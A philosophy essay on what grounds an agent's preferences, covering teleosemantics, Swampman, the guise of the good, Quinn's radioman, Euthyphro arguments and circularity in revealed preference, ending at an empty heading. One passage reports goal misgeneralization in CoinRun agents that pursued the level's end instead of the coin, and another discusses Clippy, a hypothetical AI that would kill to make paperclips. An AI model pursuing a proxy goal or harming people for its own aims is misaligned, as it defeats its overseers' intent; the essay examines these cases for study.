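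Paul Pietroski invented a case where the choice matters more. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation enables some of them to detect red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's new brain state represents a place with fewer snorf rather than the colour red, and she accepts this. Another philosopher, Price, defends the result because avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But the kimu would run eagerly towards a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf.

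The control claim is about which feature directs a preference, and for the kimu that feature is the red of the flag. Moving the red changes where the kimu go, whereas moving the snorf makes no difference. Millikan may still be right about what the kimu's brain state is *for*, but Neander's theory gives the better answer in this case because it takes into account what the animal can detect.

### A Ruth with no past

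In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a creature, now known as Swampman, that forms by chance when particles collide in a swamp and is physically identical to him. It has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's account its parts have no functions and it has no beliefs or desires. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that, in an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to scientific accounts of the mind, this case was the most important obstacle to accepting theories like Millikan's.

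Suppose the accident produced a duplicate of Ruth. The duplicate would walk into the café and order coffee. If the coffee tasted of dishwater, she would switch to tea, and if we damped the right neurons, she would order coffee less often. It is hard to believe that she doesn't prefer coffee.

Defenders of the historical view have two main replies to the intuition that a person's accidental duplicate would have desires. The first comes from Dretske, who imagined that a storm in a junkyard accidentally assembled a copy of his old car, identical except that its "fuel gauge" doesn't respond to how much fuel is in the tank. Nobody designed this gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't broken, though we might be tempted to say it is. Our sense that the duplicate has desires may be a similar mistake. The second reply is that everyday judgement isn't a reliable guide to what things are. People in 1700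 would have called any liquid that looked and tasted like water "water", even if it had a different chemical composition, and they would have been wrong. Biologists already classify some things by their history. An animal that looked exactly like a cow's calf would not be her offspring if she hadn't given birth to it.

Everyone should also accept that the duplicate can't remember Ruth's grandmother, because the duplicate never met her. But these replies work better for functions and memories than for preferences. "Broken" and "remember" seem to be partly about the past, whereas "prefers coffee" seems to be about what the duplicate is like now. If she kept living in the town, she would presumably soon learn enough for her states to acquire functions. But it would be strange if she started to prefer coffee in her second week while everything she thought, felt and did about coffee stayed the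 same.

Schroeder's theory may avoid the problem, because the taste of coffee would drive learning in the duplicate from her first cup. But the theory requires her to *represent* the taste. If Dretske is right that a state represents something only after learning or evolution has given it that function, the duplicate has no desires on Schroeder's theory either.

### Butterflies and coins

Even when an agent has an ordinary past, its history may fit several features equally well. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from milkweed, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack the substance, and the bird avoids them too. Suppose the bird has also eaten the occasional viceroy and a harmless monarch. Lockery and Stich ask what the bird's internal warning state represents.

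By Dretske's rule, the bird's state should represent only foul-tasting monarchs, because they taught the bird to avoid butterflies. Lockery and Stich object that this rule gives the wrong result for the rat. If food arrives only some of the times the rat presses the lever with the light on, the rat's internal state C would represent only the flashes of light that food followed. But the rat has plainly learned about the light in general, and goes on pressing when no food comes. If a state instead represented whatever sets it off, the bird's state would represent both monarchs and viceroys, and the bird would never be mistaken about a viceroy. Lockery and Stich conclude that functions are too imprecise to determine which of these descriptions is correct.

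Computer scientists have produced a similar case with artificial agents, whose entire training history they knew. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs past monsters and lava and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going for the coin and going for the end had always earned the same reward.

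Later work confirmed the result and showed how to prevent it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents went for the coin if its position had varied enough in training. Placing it at random in the last fifth of each level was enough for them to find it anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected a moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than to wanting the coin. The trained agent picked up coins that were in its way and ran past the others. These agents were trained on one simple game, so we can't infer how often newer and more general systems learn the wrong feature.

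The CoinRun agents, the kimu and the frog all respond to something different from what made their behaviour pay:

| Agent | What made the behaviour pay | What the agent responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | Food | Small, dark, moving things |
| Kimu | The absence of snorf | Red |
| Bird | Avoiding foul-tasting monarchs | The look of a monarch |
| CoinRun agent | The coin | The end of the level |

The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but it is more natural to say that it prefers the end of the level than that it prefers the coin and is oddly bad at getting it. This suggests that a preference need not be for whatever earned the reward. Both the coin and the end of the level went with the reward in training, so the history of rewards explains why the agent learned to respond to one of them, but not why it learned to respond to the end. That must also depend on what the agent could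 detect and what was easiest for it to learn.

The coffee Ruth drank as a child came with a certain taste, but also with sugar, warmth, caffeine and her grandmother's company. Her preference could have come to depend on any of these. We can still test which one it depends on by varying them separately now, as with the red and blue cups. If they had been varied separately in her childhood, like moving the coin during training, she might have developed a different preference.

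### Reward as evidence about values

So far, this section has treated reward as something that changes an agent. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about the theory of agents, think that people also treat it as information. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* distinguishes learning from *learning about*. A sea slug learns when its behaviour adapts to its surroundings, whereas a scientist learns about something by revising her representation of it to make it more accurate. People seem to learn about their own values in this second way. For example, Ruth might say, "I thought I'd hate living alone, but it turns out I like it."

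This is puzzling, because facts about how the world is don't seem to tell anyone how it ought to be. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain treats reward signals as fallible evidence about the agent's values, not as the values themselves. For example, someone who gets a low reward from her first mouthful of escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, might conclude that she doesn't value the dish. She has less reason to conclude this if she knows that people have a built-in aversion to ants in the mouth, since the aversion may account for the low reward. Lorell compares this to seeing a wet pavement, which is much weaker evidence of rain if the sprinklers are on.

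The proposal explains how people can be wrong about what they want, and why they sometimes persist with things they dislike at first. Ruth might have kept drinking black coffee after disliking her first cup because she put the dislike down to an ordinary aversion to bitterness. But if rewards are evidence of values, there must be values for them to be evidence of. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, which exists whether or not anyone infers it. Lorell himself asked what in the world the "real values" behind the rewards might be.

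*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* argues that values are fictional in the way Harry Potter is. We can have beliefs about Harry and learn more about him, but only through words on a page or pictures on a screen, because there is no actual boy for them to describe. Likewise, we can learn about our values only through reward signals, and there is no separate physical thing that the signals reveal.

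The problem with the pavement comparison is that it treats values as a cause. We can infer rain from a wet pavement because rain makes pavements wet, but J. K. Rowling, not Harry Potter, put the words on the page. When Ruth drinks coffee, the taste and the connections in her brain produce the reward signal. If her values are those connections, the signal is evidence of them, but then they are physical, and evolution and learning can explain how they got there. If her values are fictional, they can't make her order coffee. Her *belief* that she values the taste still could, and then her preference is grounded in that belief and whatever gives it control over her orders.

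## Preferences as responses to what is good in a state

If we asked Ruth why she likes coffee, she would probably say that it tastes good, and not mention any beliefs about her own values. Taken literally, her answer explains her preference by a fact about the coffee, which is that its taste is good. Evolution and learning may have enabled her to notice what is good about coffee, much as they enabled her to see colours. But on this view her preference is a response to the goodness itself, or at least to what she takes to be good.

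Many philosophers have held that we want things only because we see something good in them, a view called the guise of the good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, gives the usual version as the claim that an agent in some way thinks everything she desires or pursues is good. A more sweeping version covers every mental state that can move her to act. Applied to preferences, the view means that Ruth prefers one state to another only if she sees something good in the features of the first or something bad in those of the second. This would answer the control claim, because Ruth sees something good in the taste of the coffee and nothing good in the colour of the cup. It would also fit Schwarz's point that "selected" properties presuppose reasons, since it starts from what the agent counts as a reason.

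### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe brought the idea back into modern philosophy in *Intention* (1957). She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he answers that he has no purpose for it and just wants it. If we took him seriously, we would try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud symbolizes something, or he finds it delightful, or he wants something to call his own. If he rejected every suggestion and still insisted that he wanted the mud, we would no longer know what he meant by "want".

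In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling describes the structure of Anscombe's argument. If we keep asking someone "Why do you want that?", we must sometimes reach an answer that describes the thing as desirable and leaves nothing more to ask. Suppose Ruth is walking to the café to order coffee, and she wants coffee because it's delicious. It would be odd to ask why she wants something delicious. If she said she wanted it because it comes in a red cup, we would still want to know what is good about red cups.

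Anscombe didn't think people always need a reason for what they do. Kirwin (2023) notes in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* that she accepted "no particular reason" as an answer to why someone is doing something. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her two-part requirement for wanting. A man must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and the good he has in mind must really be one of the many forms of good, even if the thing he wants doesn't have it. Someone who wants a root because he thinks it will cure his cough meets this requirement, since health is a form of good even if the root does nothing for him.

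We would not understand the man in the mud example, but that doesn't prove that he doesn't want the mud. Suppose he walked for miles to find it, paid for it, and was miserable when he dropped the saucer. Most people would say that he wanted it very much, for reasons nobody could understand. An interpretivist could count our bafflement as one consideration against saying that he wants the mud, but everything he did would count in favor.

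### Radioman

In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. This makes his behaviour predictable, but he isn't trying to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, call this character radioman. They add that his actions are intentional, since he will go into a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired with explosives.

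Radioman meets most of the conditions that other theories set for a preference. His choices fit an ordering that ranks a radio being on above it being off. His state combines with his beliefs, and he doesn't act on it when he would have to give up too much. Neuroscientists might even find the cells responsible and weaken the disposition by damping them. Yet Quinn cannot see that the state gives Radioman even a slight reason to turn on a radio. It may explain why he turns radios on without making it sensible to do so.

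Here is the argument in steps:

1. Radioman's state does nothing except dispose him to turn on radios.
2. A state that only disposes someone to do something gives him no reason to do it.
3. So radioman's state gives him no reason to turn on radios.
4. Any basic preference gives the agent some reason to act on it.
5. So radioman's state is not a basic preference.

Quinn argues only as far as step 3. He adds that to make sense of acting on such a state, he would need the thought that doing so leads to something good or away from something bad. He leaves open whether the state is a desire, and writes that he is "not at all sure of the answer". Smithies and Weiss supply step 4, which turns "does not justify" into "is not a preference". (They write about desires, but their reasoning carries over.)

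They also offer an argument for step 3, which Quinn rested on intuition. In their view, someone has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one. If radioman asked himself why he kept turning on radios, he would find nothing to say in favour of it. He would have to learn that he had the disposition by watching himself, and the fact that he keeps doing something doesn't count in favour of doing it. They compare him to Ned Block's imaginary patient, who forms reliable beliefs about objects in a blind part of his visual field without any experience of seeing them. They think the patient has no reason to hold those beliefs unless he knows that he is reliable.

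For step 4, they rely on Lewis's method of defining mental states by their roles. They point out that in our everyday theory of the mind, desires both cause our actions and give us reasons, and that nothing in Lewis's method makes the causal role more important. They conclude that a state that gives no reasons shouldn't be called a "desire".

This is the weakest step, because Lewis's method doesn't require a perfect fit. Radioman's state fits the causal part well, and nothing else in him is a candidate for the role. We could just as easily say that he has a defective desire, one that moves him without giving him a reason. An economist predicting how much he would pay to reach a radio could call it a preference. But whatever we call it, radioman's relation to radios differs from Ruth's relation to coffee, and a good theory should explain how.

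### What is missing from radioman?

Quinn thinks radioman lacks the thought that his action is good in some way. T. M. Scanlon agrees, and says the urge to turn on radios is bizarre because radioman sees nothing good about their being on. Michael Smith thinks the problem is that radioman wouldn't *like* the radios to be on. Smithies and Weiss think it is that he doesn't feel attracted to turning them on. They distinguish attraction from liking because each can occur without the other. Someone may be drawn to retirement and then find it boring, or enjoy a party she had been dreading.

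Humeans, who hold that reasons for action come from desires, can use the last two suggestions to argue that Quinn's disposition is not enough to count as a desire. On their view, a person who desires something is also disposed to take pleasure in the thought of getting it and to be unhappy at the thought of going without. If radioman has no such feelings, he has no desire, so his case is no evidence that desires fail to give reasons. If the thought of every nearby radio playing does delight him, it is no longer obvious that he has no reason to turn one on. Either way, the Humean can explain the difference between him and Ruth without saying that Ruth judges anything to be good.

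Someone could also reply that the disposition is enough for a desire. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, holds that a desire is basically a disposition to bring about what one desires, and defends this view against the radioman objection. On this theory, radioman does have a desire, though an odd one. Pineda-Oliva also argues that theories on which desires are evaluations have trouble explaining why desires end. Someone who wanted to pass an exam stops wanting to once she knows she has passed, although she still thinks passing was good. This is a problem for theories of desire more than for theories of preference, because she still prefers having passed to having failed.

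The Humean reply seems the most promising of these because it explains why Quinn's case is so strange. Turning on radios without any feeling about it is more like a tic than a hobby, even if the presence of explosives would affect the behavior.

### Wanting what is bad, and wanting without judging

J. David Velleman attacked the guise of the good on different grounds. He complained in 1992 that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square" who never does anything intentionally unless he thinks it desirable. But people in a self-destructive mood want things because they would be harmful, and people in a silly mood want things they think have no particular value. These desires would not be perverse or silly if they were attempts to get value right. Velleman thinks a desire has to be right only about whether its object is attainable.

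Anscombe had already considered the extreme case, in which Milton's Satan says, "Evil be thou my good." She thought we could still ask Satan what was good about evil, and he could answer that it kept his will free and unsubmissive. Velleman objected that this makes Satan rather sappy, since he still loves the good.

Anscombe's answer can be given in almost any case. If a man in despair smashes a gift from his wife, we can say that he saw some good in the relief or in the honesty of the gesture. But if we accept any description as a form of good, nothing anyone does could count against the theory, which was also the problem with revealed preference when theorists could redescribe options freely. Anscombe avoids this problem by insisting on *real* forms of good, but then the man in despair may be a counterexample.

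Preferences raise a further difficulty because they are comparative. A heavy smoker may prefer a cigarette to a night's sleep even though she sees some good in both and sincerely judges that the sleep is much better. The good she sees in the cigarette doesn't explain why she prefers it to the sleep, since she sees more good in the sleep.

Animals are the other main difficulty. The monkeys that traded off grape juice against peppermint tea had preferences precise enough to measure, and presumably no concept of goodness. Similarly, Smithies and Weiss argue that infants and hungry animals can have reasons to seek food without believing anything about its value. They also mention Nomy Arpaly's reading of *Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck believes morality requires him to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help.

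Defenders of the view can respond in two ways. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* argues that desires can be beliefs about reasons even though we have appetites such as hunger. Others say that the thing desired only has to look good to the agent, who need not believe that it is good. A stick in water looks bent even to people who know that it is straight, and the cigarette may look good to a smoker who knows that it isn't. Perhaps grape juice looks good to a monkey in the same way.

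The second response fits the animals better, but it needs an account of "looks good" that goes beyond being drawn to something. If grape juice looks good to the monkey only in the sense that the monkey is drawn to it, the explanation is just that the monkey prefers it because it prefers it. Smithies and Weiss say that if the things we basically desire seem good to us, that may be because we desire them, and is not why we desire them.

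### Seeming good and being good

"Ruth takes the taste of coffee to be good" and "the taste of coffee is good" are different claims, and they would ground different things. Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass of petrol. There is nothing good about drinking it, but he wants to because he takes it to be gin. So a person can prefer an option that isn't good.

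Goodness is also not enough to produce a preference, since Tom is offered the same taste and prefers tea. The taste's goodness therefore can't by itself explain why Ruth's preference differs from his, but her taking the taste to be good could. Its goodness could still *justify* her preference. It might also explain why she takes the taste to be good, just as a cup's being red explains why she sees it as red.

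In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) defends an explanation of this last kind. He thinks feelings can reveal values to us, such as the particular way a face is charming or a smell disgusting. Someone who has never felt anything about such things is blind to those values, as a colour-blind person is to some colours. On this view, Tom may be missing something about coffee, and Ruth something about tea.

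Speaks (2006), in *Johnston on perception of values*, contrasts this position with two others:

- Detectivism, which is Johnston's view: things have value in themselves, and our feelings can detect it.
- Projectivism: nothing has value in itself, and we mistakenly project our feelings onto a neutral world.
- Dispositionalism: some things do have value, but this is just a disposition to produce certain responses in us.

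Johnston's main argument is that feelings make our desires intelligible to us. Speaks explains it with an example he attributes to Quinn, an urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise. We would find such an urge baffling even in ourselves, and the detectivist can explain this by saying that the urge doesn't come with any perception of something appealing. Johnston thinks a projectivist can't give this explanation, because on that view there is nothing appealing in the world to perceive. Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replies that Johnston hasn't shown that the rival views explain these facts any less well. His reply seems right, because a projectivist can explain our bafflement by pointing out that the urge comes with no feeling of attraction.

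The evolutionary evidence seems to support the projectivist. Our ancestors may have avoided infections because carcasses and waste revolted them, which would have helped them survive whether or not such things are disgusting in themselves. Johnston answers that we could equally say they survived because they had become attuned to what really is disgusting. But both sides already accept that carcasses carry infections, so the projectivist's explanation assumes less. Johnston objects that if we believed only in what is fundamental to explanation, we would have to give up a great deal else, including the everyday life with other animals that the evolutionary explanation relies on. That may give us reason to keep believing that values exist, but it doesn't show that they explain anything. If they don't, the goodness of the taste isn't what makes it control Ruth's preference.

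Creatures also differ in what appeals to them. Johnston suggests that an environment may contain many kinds of value, and that vultures may detect a value in carcasses that we can't. This view is consistent, but if every creature detects a value in whatever it likes, learning that Ruth has detected one in coffee adds little to learning that she likes it.

### The Euthyphro question

Do we prefer a state because it is good, or is it good because we prefer it? Socrates asked the same kind of question about piety and the love of the gods. In *Euthyphro and the Open Question*, Kajamies (2009) replaces the gods with God and piety with goodness, and stresses that both sides can agree on which things are good and which God loves. Even if these are exactly the same things, the two sides can still disagree about whether God loves them because they are good or they are good because God loves them.

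Lewis's 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009) gives a careful version of the second, less familiar answer. He defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something, in his sense, is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes desires them but doesn't value them. This dispositionalist theory makes goodness depend on our attitudes.

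Mark Johnston's missing-explanation argument is supposed to show that such definitions fail. Kajamies uses it to reconstruct Socrates's reasoning:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "loved by God".
2. God loves good things because they are good, and this is a real explanation.
3. If we replace a phrase with another that means the same, we can't turn a real explanation into an empty one.
4. But if we replace "good" with "loved by God", we get "God loves these things because God loves them", which is empty.
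5. So "good" doesn't mean the same as "loved by God".

The same argument applies to Lewis's definition. Many people would say that we are disposed to value friendship because it is good. If "good" just means "such that we are disposed to value it", this becomes "We are disposed to value friendship because we are disposed to value it", which explains nothing. *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) outlines how Johnston's argument applies to several other theories, including John McDowell's comparison of value with what we perceive.

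Defining the good as what it is *appropriate* to love doesn't help. Pruss (2018), in *Generalizing the Euthyphro argument*, objects that it is appropriate for the gods to love pious actions because those actions are pious, so piety still explains the love, rather than the other way around.

The principle in step 3 can't apply to explanations that just spell out a concept, so Kajamies excludes them. "Fred is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man" explains what Fred's being a bachelor consists in, but if we replace "an unmarried man" with "a bachelor", the sentence explains nothing. The argument therefore works only if "we value it because it is good" does more than spell out a concept.

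Its conclusion also applies only to what words mean. Kajamies compares goodness with water. It is necessarily true that something is water exactly when it is H2O, but chemists had to discover this, so the two terms don't mean the same thing. Similarly, God might love all and only good things in every possible world because he never makes a mistake about what is good. His love would then depend on their goodness.

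Lewis's side can respond by giving up step 2. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, accepts that the explanation is missing and says that there should not be one. *The Simpsons*, for example, is funny because it tends to amuse us, and it would no longer be funny if our sense of humour changed completely. There is a causal explanation of why it amuses us, perhaps that it makes us expect a connection between ideas that we know are unconnected. But nobody would say that the funniness of such things causes our tendency to be amused by them. López de Sa thinks the same is true of value. Something explains why we are disposed to value certain things, but their being good is not the cause.

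He admits that this rests on intuitions a realist may not share, and that a realist can deny that values have to cause anything to be real. His response is convincing for coffee, because the flavour acts on Ruth's tongue and brain, and its deliciousness doesn't seem to be a further cause. It is less convincing for pain, since many people would insist that we want to relieve pain because it is bad. Anyone who accepts the response gives up the idea that we prefer things because they are good, and so has to look for the ground of preference somewhere else.

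A definition like Lewis's must also specify whose responses count. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, asks how such theories should deal with people who are disposed to respond differently. If Ruth and Tom respond differently to coffee even under ideal conditions, we can say that it is good for one of them and not for the other, or that it isn't a value at all. David Enoch raises a related difficulty in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Philosophers who define value by our responses usually privilege some responses over others. A realist can justify this easily, because we judge most things more accurately when calm and well informed. It is harder to justify if no facts about value exist independently of our responses.

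### An agent that values paperclips

Ruth and Tom disagree about drinks, and few people think that either of them is wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a more troubling disagreement, between people who care about things like joy and friendship and Clippy, an imaginary AI system that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Suppose that Clippy's preferences are perfectly coherent. Carlsmith sets out three views of what it should do:

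| View | What Clippy should do | What Clippy would want if it understood everything |
|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | Promote flourishing | Paperclips |
| Internalist realism | Promote flourishing | Flourishing |
| Subjectivism | Make paperclips | Paperclips |

Internalist and externalist realists both hold that some things are worth promoting whatever anyone happens to care about. Externalists add that someone could fully understand this and still have no motivation to promote those things. Carlsmith imagines that helium turns out to be what really matters. Philosophers prove that we should make as much of it as we can, and everyone understands the proof, but no one changes what they do.

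The internalist realist thinks that anyone who fully understood why something was good would want it. On this view, with enough patience, we could persuade Clippy to share our values, or it could persuade us to share its values. Carlsmith finds this the most appealing form of realism, but he thinks its defenders should admit that they only hope for, and do not yet have, an explanation of how facts about value could change what motivates an agent, whatever it cared about before.

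The subjectivist holds that what an agent should do depends on what it would care about if it understood the facts fully and vividly. On this view, we can fight Clippy or trade with it, but we can't show that it is mistaken about what ultimately matters. Carlsmith acknowledges the ugly consequence that Clippy should make paperclips even if it has to kill someone to do so. Some subjectivists try to soften this with a theory of language that makes "Clippy shouldn't kill Bob" true when we say it and "I should kill Bob" true when Clippy says it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Sharon Street's related argument that if other communities had used their evaluative words for different properties, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would settle whose sense of "good" was better.

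Whether goodness can ground preferences depends more on whether a theory links goodness to motivation than on whether the theory is realist. On externalist realism, Clippy could be badly wrong about what to promote, but its preference for paperclips would not depend on their being good. Our own preference for flourishing could have arisen in the same way and be right only by luck. Subjectivists can't use value to explain basic preferences either, because they think value depends on attitudes. Only internalist realism says that goodness itself can change what an agent prefers, and nobody has a working account of that view.

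Quinn's argument is also a problem for the subjectivist. If Clippy is like the radioman, with a disposition to make paperclips but no feeling or thought in favour of them, then step 3 implies that it has no reason to make any. A subjectivist who thinks Clippy should make paperclips has to say either that it cares about them in a way that goes beyond having this disposition, or that a bare disposition can give an agent a reason.

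Suppose Clippy does care about paperclips in the richer way, and we ask it Anscombe's question: why does it want another paperclip? It answers that there would then be one more paperclip. To us this is no better than the man's answer about the mud, but Clippy might find a further "why?" as pointless as we would find asking Ruth why she wants something delicious. "It's delicious" satisfies us at least partly because we like delicious things too.

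## Whether the explanations are circular and where they can stop

"It's delicious" explains Ruth's order only to someone who already likes delicious things. Other explanations of preference may have a similar fault. Some may assume the preference they are meant to explain, and others may satisfy us only until someone asks "why?" again.

### The argument in steps

Joan Robinson and Amartya Sen both suspected that revealed preference was circular or empty. We can turn the suspicion of circularity into an argument about Ruth:

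1. Ruth's choices of coffee ground her preference for coffee.
2. Her preference for coffee explains her choices of coffee.
3. If A grounds B, and B explains C, then A helps to explain C.
4. So Ruth's choices of coffee help to explain themselves.
5. Nothing helps to explain itself.

Steps 1 to 3 imply step 4, which step 5 contradicts, so a consistent view must reject at least one of steps 1, 2, 3 and 5. Beck gives the example of a diner who picks the vegetarian dish. If his preference for vegetarian food is nothing more than his picking it, then "he chose it because he prefers it" means "he chose it because he chose it".

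This argument differs from a complaint about evidence, though the two are easy to confuse. The economist Irving Fisher wrote that "each man acts as he desires". Alan Sweezy called this circular, because we can discover a man's desires only from his actions. Murray Rothbard replied in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that human action is by its nature motivated by desire, so we can infer particular desires from what people do. He is right that this need not be circular. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection, but only because the infection is distinct from the fever. Likewise, Rothbard's reply helps only if a desire is distinct from the action, and anyone who thinks it is would reject step 1 anyway.

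### Which step to give up

Most of the positions in this debate reject step 1. Dietrich and List explain Franz's trip to Starbucks by his preference for coffee and his belief that there was coffee at Starbucks but none in his office. On their view, the trip is evidence of the preference but does not ground it. People who identify a preference with a brain mechanism, or with a response to something good, can say the same. A historical theorist can even allow that some of Ruth's choices help ground her preference, provided they are past choices, because an order she placed last year can help explain today's order without explaining itself.

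The economist Ken Binmore accepts step 1 and rejects step 2. In an example of his that Vredenburgh (2023) discusses in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, Pandora chooses b rather than a. Binmore thinks it is a fallacy to say that she does so because b has more utility for her. He adds that she doesn't even choose b because she prefers it, since we say that she prefers b only because she chooses it. Clarke, in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, defends a similar claim, that economists who assign preferences are just describing choices in shorthand, and argues that they can say this without accepting the less respectable doctrines that often went with it. The view is consistent, and an economist who holds it can forecast what Pandora will choose, but can't use her preferences to explain why she chooses it.

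A behaviourist who wants to keep step 2 might leave the choice she is explaining out of the pattern. Ruth's orders on all the other days would then explain her order on Tuesday. But Tuesday's and Wednesday's orders would help to explain each other, so the explanation would still be circular, though the circle would be longer. The behaviourist could avoid this by counting only earlier orders. But these can affect today's order only if they have left something behind in Ruth, such as a habit, and then the habit, rather than the orders, would explain what she did.

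Another defence of step 2 uses the popular theory that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Beck accepts that one choice can cause another in this sense. If he had not chosen to turn on the gas, he would not have chosen to ignite the lighter. But turning on the gas isn't a preference for igniting the lighter, so this doesn't show that a preference can cause the choices it consists in. Behaviourists can also explain choices by their contexts. If Ruth orders tea when she has an important meeting and coffee when she doesn't, then moving the meeting will change her order. This is a real causal explanation, but the cause it identifies is the meeting, and Tom might have the same meeting and order the same tea as always.

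The argument is also a problem for interpretivists, although they are not behaviourists. On their view, Ruth's behaviour largely determines which interpretation of her is best, and so it partly grounds her preference. They also want to say that she orders coffee because she prefers it. If explanation is transitive, as step 3 claims, each order she places helps to explain itself, though only a little.

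In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) proposes that behaviourists adopt a different account of explanation. Unificationists think that we explain facts by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. On this account, we explain Ruth's order this morning by showing that it fits the same pattern as hundreds of others. But it isn't obvious that a pattern can explain an event that is part of it. Philosophers of science have had the same dispute about the laws of nature.

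### If laws only summarise events

We explain an apple's fall by the law of gravitation. Philosophers called Humeans, after David Hume, think that such laws don't make apples fall. In their view, the world is an arrangement of particular qualities in space and time, called the Humean mosaic, and no part of it makes another part necessary.

Loewer's *Two Accounts of Laws and Time* sets out the most influential version, David Lewis's best-system account. A list of every event in the mosaic would be complete but hopelessly complicated, while a very simple theory might contain almost no information. The laws are the general truths that belong to the theory with the best balance of simplicity and information. Suppose physicists measure the spin of a long series of electrons. A complete record might be very long, but it takes only one line to say that each result has an even chance of being "up",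 whatever the others are. If that line belongs to the best theory, it is a law.

Non-Humeans think that laws, or something closely connected to them, make things happen. Tim Maudlin holds that laws are basic features of reality that produce later states of the world from earlier ones. Others hold that mass, for example, produces an attractive force by its nature. On either view, the law of gravitation does not depend on this apple's fall, whereas on Lewis's view it does, because the fall is one of the many events that the best theory summarises. Critics therefore object that Lewis's law can't explain the fall. This is the same objection that the five steps set out about Ruth's preference.

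Loewer replies that the critics have confused two kinds of explanation. A metaphysical explanation of a fact shows what more fundamental facts ground it. A scientific explanation of an event typically cites earlier events and laws to show why it occurred. Humeans can say that the mosaic metaphysically explains the law and the law scientifically explains the apple's fall. These explanations run in opposite directions, but they don't form a circle because they are of different kinds. *Nomothetic Explanation and Humeanism about Laws of Nature* supports the distinction by arguing that scientists and metaphysicians have different aims in giving explanations.

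Lange, in *Grounding, scientific explanation and Humean Laws*, accepts Loewer's distinction for the sake of argument, but denies that it removes the circle. He thinks the two kinds of explanation combine as step 3 describes: if one fact scientifically explains another, then whatever grounds the first also helps to explain the second scientifically. This seems right in ordinary cases. The gas pressure inside a balloon explains why the balloon expands, and the pressure consists in molecules hitting the rubber, so these collisions help to explain the expansion. But on the Humean view, the apple's fall helps to ground the law, and the law scientifically explains the fall, so by the same principle the fall helps to explain itself.

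Duguid (2021) answers Lange by rejecting the principle. He argues that Humeans explain an event by showing that it belongs to a wider pattern. We learn something about the apple's fall when we learn that the tides and the orbits of the planets belong to the same pattern, but we would learn nothing more from being told that the pattern also includes this apple. So the fall helps make the law a law but need not help make it explanatory. Duguid also argues that his approach makes sense of the ordinary cases that persuaded people to accept the principle.

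Marshall (2015), in *Humean laws and explanation*, rejects Loewer's distinction but still thinks the objection fails, because it conflates two types of facts and Humeans should count only one of them as laws. In *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature* (2023), Lange presents a further argument that Humeans must accept either that laws don't really explain anything or that their account of laws is viciously circular. The disagreement seems to be about whether explaining an event requires something that brings it about. Loewer (2019), in *Humean Laws and Explanation*, describes the objection that laws have to govern events to explain them. Someone who accepts that requirement won't accept any pattern as an explanation, however wide it is.

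### Ruth's pattern and the laws of nature

A feature rule for Ruth, like one of Dennett's real patterns, resembles a law on Lewis's account because it sums up a long list of facts in one line. We can also learn something from patterns of choice. If a new waiter asks why Ruth ordered coffee today and hears "she always does", he learns that there was nothing special about today. A behaviourist who agrees with Duguid can therefore keep steps 1 and 2 and reject the principle in step 3 that explanation carries through. Interpretivists can do the same.

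But Humeans can justify stopping at the pattern in a way that behaviourists cannot. According to Humeans, nothing lies beneath the mosaic, so there is nothing further for the laws to summarise. Ruth's orders do have something beneath them, namely her brain. Brains are also part of the mosaic, so a Humean about laws can accept that preferences are mechanisms in the brain. Humeanism therefore gives no support to behaviourism.

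Tom's case is a further difficulty for the comparison with gravitation. The law of gravitation applies to every apple, so we never have to explain why it applies to one and not another. The taste rule works for Ruth but not for Tom, and the control claim is about that difference. Placing Ruth's order in her pattern and Tom's in his describes the difference again without explaining it.

The mosaic also contains only what actually happens, whereas a behaviourist usually wants to include what Ruth *would* order from menus she never sees. A Humean would derive claims about those orders from the laws of nature and the actual state of the world, including the state of Ruth's brain. So the more a behaviourist relies on hypothetical choices, the less the behaviourist's pattern resembles the mosaic.

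### The dormitive virtue

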